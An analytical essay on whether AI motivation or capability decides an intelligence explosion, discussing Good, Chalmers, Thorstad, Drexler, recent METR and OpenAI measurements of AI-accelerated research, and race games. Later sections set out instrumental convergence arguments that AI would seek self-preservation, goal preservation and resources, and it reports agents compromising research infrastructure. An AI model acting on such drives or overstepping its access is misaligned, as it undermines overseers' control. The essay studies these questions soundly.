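# Is an AI's motivation or its capability the key factor in an intelligence explosion?

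## What does it mean to call motivation the key factor?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve themselves or design their successors, and the improved systems then do the same. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call the explosion "the singularity". That term has several other meanings, but here it refers only to an intelligence explosion and its immediate results.

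Motivation is whatever steers how a system uses its capability. Arguments about intelligence explosions usually start from capability, or what machines can do if they try. But a machine that can design a better machine need not do so, and a superintelligence able to cure diseases could presumably also do a great deal of harm. Calling motivation the key factor could mean that it determines whether an explosion happens or how the explosion turns out, and these two claims need different evidence. It is also logically difficult to single out motivation, because motivation and capability produce results only in combination.

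### The original argument

The classic argument comes from a British statistician. I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. From there the argument takes four short steps:

1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
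3. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition of ultraintelligence doesn't justify moving from what a machine could do (step 2) to what would happen (step 3). A machine might be better than everyone at designing machines and still not design any.

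Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The 1965 paper presents the same worry as a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could change itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. This addresses the fear of replacement, but not the case of a machine that has no interest in any kind of improvement.

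The docility condition in step 4 limits what people can expect after the explosion, not the explosion itself, which happens in step 3 whether or not the machine is docile. An ultraintelligent machine would very likely know how people could control it, so the open question is whether it would tell them, which depends on its motivation. Quotations of the passage tend to omit the condition, as Gizmodo pointed out in an article on the paper. The best-known philosophical treatment of the argument, which Chalmers published in 2010, quotes Good only up to the words "need ever make".

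Good had made the point about outcomes more strongly a few years earlier. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined spending $100 million on a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and whether it led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he returned to this uncertainty. Another author had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

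Good's forecasts were poor. In 1962 he guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that they would arrive before the end of the century. But the four steps don't include dates, so the missed deadlines don't refute them.

### The argument restated

Good's version of the argument relies on the word "intelligence", and many researchers doubt that the word names one measurable thing. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that it doesn't need the word.

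The rebuilt version begins with a self-amplifying capacity, G. Systems with more of G are better, in at least the same proportion, at making systems with G. Programming ability is a candidate, since people can plausibly write a program that programs better than they do, that program could write a better one, and so on. But an explosion in programming skill would matter little if nothing else improved with it, so the argument also needs a correlation between G and some other capacity, H, that people care about, such as the capacity to do science or to wage war. The systems also have to use these capacities, which Chalmers calls manifestation. He summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity".

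Motivation enters this formula through manifestation. Chalmers assumes that anyone who is capable of doing something, sufficiently motivated to do it and in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Manifestation can therefore fail because circumstances are bad (a war, a shortage of energy) or because those involved are unmotivated or motivated not to act. He calls the second kind of obstacle a motivational defeater. Motivation also affects the correlation, though less visibly. Chalmers doubts that skill at designing systems correlates with happiness, but finds it more plausible that it correlates with the ability to create happy systems. Happiness would then explode too, if the designers chose to use that ability.

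The self-amplifying part rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He contrasts this with a case of diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Put the original human designers at 100 and let each generation build the next:

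| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, halving each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 121.0 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | about 10,670 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the level after *n* generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. It grows without limit, and at generation 49 it passes a hundred times the human level, which Chalmers offers as a possible mark of superintelligence. With halving gains, every machine still improves on its maker, but the level never exceeds about 121.4. So machines' ability to build better machines does not produce an explosion unless the gains stay large enough.

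The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Replying to critics in a second article, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that the argument's definitions already require each generation to beat the last by at least a fixed amount, so shrinking gains don't count as steps. This is logically correct, but as Chalmers grants, critics can still deny that such steps will keep coming. To argue that they will, he notes that small differences in design ability seem to matter a great deal among humans. Turing gave the world the computer, while an average person of the same period designed nothing of importance. This example is suggestive, but it concerns one step at the human level, and the argument requires many steps beyond it.

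"Ten per cent more intelligent" has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of intelligence. On a logarithmic measure, the middle column of the table rises in equal steps, so each step is a smaller percentage increase than the last. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of who is cleverer than whom.

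All of this arithmetic assumes that each generation builds the next. Suppose the third generation could build a fourth but does not, and nobody else does either. The middle column then stops at 133.1, even though the capacity for further growth remains.

### Capability, motivation and goals

Capability is what a system can do if it tries. Motivation covers a system's goals, values and stable tendencies, and calling these motivation does not imply that the system has feelings. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might be able to feel after all. Chalmers groups goals, desires and preferences under the term "values", and admits that describing a very alien system this way may be a sort of anthropomorphism. The practical test is whether describing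 a system in terms of goals helps to predict what it does.

Propensity, the measurable side of motivation, is how often a system does something when it is able to. Regulators already distinguish propensity from capability. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for companies that provide AI models requires them to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. One such propensity is the tendency to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact. A model need not want to hallucinate for this tendency to affect what people get from its knowledge, and the tendency belongs with motivation in the broad sense used here.

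A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses this distinction to argue for the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The distinction also matters for an intelligence explosion. A system whose only final goal is to prove theorems might build a more intelligent successor because the successor would prove more of them, without valuing successors for their own sake. Someone who examined only the system's final goals would find no wish to improve AI, even though the system could still do so.

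Alignment is the match between an AI's motivation and what a particular person or group wants, so a system can be aligned with its makers but misaligned with everyone else. In this section, a "benign" system is one that is benign towards people in general.

### Whose motivation, and what it decides

Chalmers's list of things that might prevent an explosion includes the motives of both humans and machines. Humans may be disinclined to create advanced AI, or may use law, money or military force to stop others from creating it. Machines may be disinclined to create successors, perhaps because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. A government or company makes the decision in the first case, and an AI system makes it in the second.

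Here "motivation" means the motivation of the AI systems, and the motives of owners, engineers and governments count as a rival explanation. If human motives were included, the claim that motivation is the key factor would be close to trivial, since nobody builds anything without some motive. The line between the two is not always sharp. An AI system with no views about successors will still build one if its owner orders it to and it obeys. The wish for a successor is then the owner's, but the readiness to obey is a stable tendency of the system and so part of its motivation.

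Calling motivation the key factor can mean two different things. The claim about onset is that motivation decides whether an intelligence explosion happens at all. Good's worry about a selfish machine is an early example. The claim about outcome is that motivation decides whether an explosion turns out well or badly, as in the 1959 IBM lecture. Chalmers endorses a cautious form of the outcome claim when he writes that what happens in a world with superintelligence "may be largely determined" by what the superintelligence values.

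The claim that motivation sets off an intelligence explosion and the claim that it determines the outcome can each be true without the other. Imagine that companies compete so hard that they push AI research through every stage using perfectly obedient systems, which have no preference for or against better AI. The systems' own ambitions would play no part in setting off the explosion, yet whatever goals the last generation ended up with might determine everything that happened afterwards. Or imagine that machines set off an explosion because they value intelligence, but human institutions are strong enough to keep the results harmless whatever the machines want. Motivation would then cause the explosion without determining its outcome. An argument that machines would seek self-improvement is therefore no evidence that their values would determine the result, although writers on the subject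 easily treat it as such.

### What "key" can mean when two causes interact

Even when the claims are separated, the word "key" is a problem. For the claim about outcome, suppose that AI systems are either weak or strong in capability and either benign or hostile in motivation. The table gives the chance that each combination leads to a disaster. The numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't depend on their exact size.

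| | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% | 2% |
| Strong | 5% | 80% |

How much either motivation or capability matters depends on the other. Going from benign to hostile adds 1 percentage point among weak systems and 75 among strong ones. Going from weak to strong adds 4 points if the system is benign and 78 if it is hostile.

Risk rises by 79 points from the safest corner of the table to the most dangerous one. Hostility alone adds 1 point, and strength alone adds 4. The other 74 appear only when a system is both hostile and strong, so there is no sensible way to divide them between the two causes.

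The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper), which compares two ways of building a wall. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin considers it even more absurd to divide a person's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

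Scientists tried to get around this problem with the analysis of variance, which is Lewontin's real target. The method aims to split up the differences in height across a population, rather than one person's height, into a share that goes with differences in genes and a share that goes with differences in environment. Lewontin objects that these shares depend on which genes and which environments happen to be common in the population at the time. If the mix changes, the shares change, even though genes and environments affect height exactly as they did before.

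The same thing happens with the invented table. Suppose nine in ten systems are strong and nine in ten are benign, with no link between the two. On average, turning a system from benign to hostile then raises the risk by 67.6 points, while turning it from weak to strong raises it by 11.4, so motivation looks like the key factor. If instead nine in ten are weak and nine in ten are hostile, the averages are 8.4 points for motivation and 70.6 for capability. The ranking reverses even though the table stays the same.

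There is one exception, which Lewontin calls additivity. If the strong and hostile cell were 6% instead of 80%, hostility would add 1 percentage point everywhere and strength would add 4. Capability would then be four times as important as motivation, whatever the mix of systems. But additivity seems a poor assumption for AI, because the worry about a hostile superintelligence is that its hostility would have great ability behind it.

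Lewontin advises studying the whole table of combinations, which biologists call a norm of reaction, instead of looking for each factor's share. He illustrates this with an experiment that measured how well fruit-fly larvae of different genetic types survived at three temperatures. Some types survived better than others at one temperature but worse at another.

So if all the AI systems ever studied belonged in the weak row, a careful survey of the harm they did would show that motivation hardly matters. That would be true of those systems, but we couldn't use it to predict how much motivation matters in strong ones. Lewontin warns against the corresponding mistake in medicine. Even if genes account for all the present variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely.

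Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for not clearly separating effects from the measurable factors behind them, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The table above is open to the same criticism. "Hostile" is only a column label, and we could not learn from a jump from 5% to 80% which tendency caused it or how an engineer could detect that tendency in a particular system.

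A claim about the key factor can still make sense if it specifies what is held fixed. The claim about onset holds capability fixed and is that motivation decides whether systems able to build better ones do so. The claim about outcome assumes that the explosion has happened, which leaves only the bottom row of the table, where only motivation varies.

That way of setting up the question favours motivation from the start, and it is reasonable to reject it. Someone who doubts that anybody can make a strong system reliably benign will instead assume the system will be hostile. They will care most about the 78-point difference in risk between weak and strong systems, and so about whether to build strong systems at all. The invented numbers slightly favour this view, since making the strong and hostile system weak lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 2%, while making it benign lowers the risk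 only to 5%. But the table covers only the risk of disaster, not whatever good a strong and benign system might do.

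## Is an explosion more likely to be stopped by lack of motivation or by lack of capability?

If motivation decides whether an intelligence explosion happens, the process must be able to stop while machines are still capable of continuing it. MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), an essay by the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, describes how that might happen. Boyden thought futurists had concentrated on intelligence and ignored changes in motivation that might come with it. People who achieve difficult things tend to pursue them doggedly, sometimes against the evidence, and a more intelligent machine need not be more dogged. It might realize that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead.

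Boyden therefore wanted engineers to build in "motivation amplification", a continuing desire to give each new generation a motivation that sustains itself. The first machine has to want a successor, and so does each machine after it. Boyden thought motivation could fail in other ways too. A more intelligent machine can think of more things to do, which may distract it from its original goal or make it slower to choose. It can also start to pursue something that only imitates that goal, as happens in drug addiction.

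The contrast in the essay's title comes from mathematics. Repeating a rule can produce runaway growth, as adding 10% each time does. But some rules have a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. "Halve the number and add 50" has a fixed point at 100, and repeating it brings other numbers closer to 100, so 120 becomes 110, then 105, then 102.5. Boyden feared that a technological society might settle at such a point, with lots of people watching videos forever.

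Loss of motivation can look exactly like loss of ability. Suppose every machine could make its successor 10% more capable by working at full effort, and half the effort brings half the gain. If each machine puts in half as much effort as its maker did, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. These gains match Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, and capability again levels off at about 121.4. Someone who saw only the sequence of machines couldn't tell which explanation was right. They would have to make one machine try harder, by instructing or retraining it, and see whether the gains recovered.

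That test also shows where Boyden's argument is weak. If an instruction is enough to restore the effort, the machine only needs to be willing to follow instructions, not to have a lasting desire of its own. Boyden's examples, a bored robot and an addict, have their own drives and the freedom to act on them. The essay makes a good case that motivation isn't guaranteed to last as intelligence grows, but it gives no evidence that motivation tends to fade.

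### Chalmers's obstacles

Chalmers gives a fuller list of obstacles to an explosion, based on his formula of self-amplification, correlation and manifestation. Structural obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long enough. Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may shrink. With a correlation obstacle, some capacity explodes but nothing that people care about rises with it. The remaining obstacles, situational ones and motivational defeaters, stop systems from using capacities they have.

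Chalmers thinks the most serious obstacles to an explosion are those that stop systems from using their capacities, and that motivational obstacles are the most likely of these. He holds both views tentatively and thinks it far from obvious that anything will prevent an explosion. He favours motivation mainly because he finds the other obstacles less convincing. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence, and that foreseeable energy supplies should last for many generations of machines. His ranking therefore depends on how strong his case is against the other obstacles.

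The categories are also hard to separate. If a company runs out of money for computers, that could count as an unfavourable circumstance or as a lack of capacity to build the next system. Chalmers notes this difficulty and says it doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters more here, because investors' unwillingness to fund the company may have caused the shortage.

Chalmers considers the reply that motivational defeaters may not prevent an explosion, because it may take only one system that is more intelligent than any human and greatly values building still more intelligent ones. Suppose fifty groups each have a machine able to build a better one, and each machine has a 95% chance of being unwilling, independently of the rest. The chance that all fifty are unwilling is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But if a structural limit means that nobody can build the tenth generation, the explosion stops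 there even if some machines are willing to continue.

But the machines may well not be independent. If all fifty came from similar training and shared a single tendency, the chance that all were unwilling would return to 95%. Chalmers also cautions that the enthusiastic system may have to come first, because existing systems of similar ability may control it and prevent an explosion. Lack of motivation can therefore prevent an explosion only if nearly all systems are unwilling or the unwilling ones can restrain the rest.

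### The case for limits on capability

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion would probably fail for structural reasons. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

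Much of Thorstad's case is that research gets harder as a field matures. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. A billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research with huge increases in labour and capital. Replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

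How much this matters depends on how fast the effort grows. Thorstad discusses a formula from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose machines do all the design work, so optimization power rises in proportion to their intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year, so there is no explosion. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, intelligence grows faster than exponentially and in theory becomes infinite in a finite time.

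So an explosion could still happen even if research gets harder. The semiconductor industry had to hire and train its extra researchers, whereas an AI company that makes a better AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Research effort might then grow faster than difficulty. Thorstad replies that even a modest decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, and this seems right if the explosion has to cover many orders of magnitude. He concedes that the decline matters less for research that goes only a little beyond what we know. A shorter burst of growth that left machines well ahead of people could still be extremely important, even if it fell far short of what he calls a singularity.

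Bottlenecks are a separate problem. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. The table extends his example, assuming the steps happen one after another.

| Share of the work that AI can speed up | Overall speed if AI does that share 10 times faster | Overall speed if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
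| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Better AI brings little benefit near the top of the table, because most of the remaining time goes on work it can't speed up, plausibly including building chip factories and generating electricity. The usual reply is that the share of such work isn't fixed, since a more capable system can take over work that its predecessor couldn't. But that reply is incomplete without a reason to expect AI to take over the last few per cent as well.

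Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power accompanied only linear improvements in performance. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because their ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. The problem of choosing a measure again affects critics of the explosion as much as its defenders.

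Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person samples one moment, early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is different from skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem correct. They remove a reason to believe that large gains will continue, but they don't show that the gains will stop.

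Two further points support Chalmers. Designers don't always have to improve systems in small steps, because they can sometimes see a promising design that is very different from current ones and go straight to it. And if gains in intelligence do diminish, a limited gain combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. We can't settle by reflection how far these points outweigh Thorstad's, because that depends on how quickly research effort and research difficulty are growing.

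### Does any machine have to want it?

Boyden's picture and the reply about a single enthusiastic machine both assume that something in the loop must want better machines. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, rejected this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data, running training and testing the results. Drexler imagined separate AI services doing each of these tasks within a limited scope, the way a translation program translates the text it receives and then stops. Better services would produce better components, which engineers would use to build better services.

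On this picture, the improvement is recursive even though no single system improves itself or aims at improvement. The motivation to build better AI comes from the people and companies that order the work. Boyden's listless superintelligence wouldn't be an obstacle, because the work wouldn't depend on its enthusiasm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes the loop as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. It adds that the improvements from one cycle have to increase the capacity for further improvement, and that a growing role for AI in research doesn't prove that they do.

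One objection to Drexler is that customers prefer systems that manage a whole project to systems that need someone to connect the pieces. The companies have moved in that direction, and for research they now use agents that plan and work for hours. But an agent can work for a long time on a goal that somebody else gave it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who tried a commercial AI system as an ordinary user, reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that one general request was enough for it to train a small language model from scratch. Asked to improve the model, the system then tried various changes, apparently with some success. This was not recursive self-improvement, because the small model was far less capable than the system that trained it, but it does show how little initiative the system needed.

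People also direct the research at the large AI companies. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text the agents produced, and people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

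### How much AI speeds up AI research

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, subtitled "The jagged frontier" and published on 18 November 2026, covers the tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that this average covers large differences between types of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for users.

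These success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which are presumably the ones they expected to succeed. A doubled success rate also doesn't mean that research went twice as fast. According to the September post, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

Independent testing shows the same rapid rise in ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models. These results are evidence of capability, but they don't measure how much faster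 a company using the models makes progress.

METR addressed that question directly at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of more than eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

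The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

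METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. If the 80% refers to the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. But this calculation assumes that the contributions of AI and other causes can be added together. If researchers with better ideas also get more out of their agents, Lewontin's objection to dividing up joint causes applies here too.

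Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. The company's own public figure had been slightly lower. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

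Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes it to show no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that missing evidence matters for the argument with Thorstad. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On this evidence, sceptics about acceleration have been too cautious so far.

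A faster pace becomes an explosion only if the speed-up itself keeps growing as the models improve. If AI had doubled the speed of research once and then had no further effect, progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating. METR's main result compares only two periods, so Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example, that it uses one point on a curve as evidence for the rest, applies here too. By the bottleneck arithmetic, a company that has doubled its pace has removed half the time its work used to take. To go ten times faster than it originally did, it would have to remove nine-tenths, and the evaluators found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

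In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025, before these measurements were made. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement. Interviewees at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so we can infer little about the field as a whole from these proportions.

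The participants' reasons are more informative. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Field and colleagues do not list a machine's unwillingness among the constraints. OpenAI doesn't either. In its posts, it names difficult tasks, scarce computing power and the need for human steering. This is some evidence against Boyden's prediction for current systems, which seem to stall more often because they can't do the task than because they won't. It is much weaker evidence about far more capable systems, which might have their own reasons to refuse.

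### Will people decide to stop?

The motives of developers and governments can stop an explosion just as well as the motives of machines can. Some of those involved want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company published its September figures.

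OpenAI has also stopped some work for safety reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) on the latest models it intended to release. In August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks. Over the following week, OpenAI reports, the computing power it allocated to models of that class fell by another 59.2%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the loss. Reluctance about one model mostly shifted the work to others, which suggests that a motivational defeater would have to cover the whole research programme to have much effect.

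It would also have to cover competitors. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Conitzer turned this sort of reasoning into a game in which two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each start causes both parties an expected damage of *r*. In the basic version the damage adds up, so if both start, each receives 1 − 2*r*.

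The table gives the result for one of the parties. The last row uses a second version of the game, in which two starts are no more dangerous than one because recursive self-improvement either always leads to disaster or never does, and nobody knows which.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
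| *r* = 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When the damage adds up, starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so it pays to start whenever *r* is below 1. Both parties do better by starting together than by holding back together only if *r* is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1 they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each has reason to start although both would prefer that neither did. Above 1, starting is a mistake even for a party that cares only about itself. In this version, competition forces the parties into a race they would rather avoid only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1, so it is wrong to assume that it always does.

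In the second version, if the other party is going to start anyway, the danger already exists, and joining in brings the benefit of 1 without adding to it. If the other party holds back, starting is worthwhile only when *r* is below 1. At *r* = 3/2 there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both start and one in which neither does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a semi-detached house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one lit candle is enough to burn down the whole house. Each neighbour can reason that giving up candles is pointless while the other still lights them. They might have started lighting candles when the only ones on sale were tiny and harmless, much as AI companies got used to moving ahead when their systems were weaker.

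In this version, whether a party should hold back depends on *p*, the probability that the other party starts. Starting gives 1 − *r* whatever happens, and holding back gives −*rp* on average, so holding back is better when *p* is below 1 − 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2, a party should hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will start is less than one in three. At *r* = 10, it should hold back unless it thinks that chance is above 90%. Two parties who both believe that the danger is very great can therefore have good reason to hold back even if they distrust each other quite a lot.

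The two parties may not agree about the danger. Conitzer gives both the same *r*, but suppose that one believes it is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist starts whatever the other does. If the damage isn't cumulative, the pessimist then does better by starting too, despite thinking it a terrible idea. A single confident developer can therefore overcome everyone else's reluctance, as the single enthusiastic machine does in the reply to motivational defeaters. If the damage is cumulative, the pessimist still holds back, but the optimist starts anyway.

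## Would a machine able to improve itself have reason not to?

Developers who hold back from building a more intelligent machine usually do so because they might not be able to control it. A machine that could build its own successor might hold back for the same reason. Most writers on the subject, however, have expected nearly any capable machine to try to become more capable, whatever its goal.

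### Why almost any goal seems to favour self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies they will show unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied the idea to a robot that only plays chess. A change that lets the robot learn faster or compute more efficiently will improve every future game, so few other actions could do as much for its goal. Omohundro doubted that engineers could stop the robot from improving itself. If they gave it a revulsion to changing itself, it might build another machine to do the computations it couldn't do.

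Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal.
- **Goal-content integrity:** an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.
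- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection:** better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition:** matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because an instrumental goal need not feel like an urge. For example, people with very different aims all have reason to fill in a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

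Self-improvement is mainly a form of cognitive enhancement, which the instrumental convergence thesis treats as useful for many different final goals. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems has a reason to build a more intelligent successor, and so does one that counts grains of sand, makes paper clips or cures diseases. The thesis therefore seems to let us make predictions about machines whose final goals we don't know.

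Bostrom's version of the argument is more cautious than many summaries of it. He accepts that intelligence has costs, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom is most confident about an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

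Two items on the list, cognitive enhancement and goal-content integrity, can also conflict, because a machine that changes itself to think better might alter something its goals depend on. Omohundro recognised that a robot that accidentally altered its own goals would behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected machines to study themselves in detail first and then make the changes.

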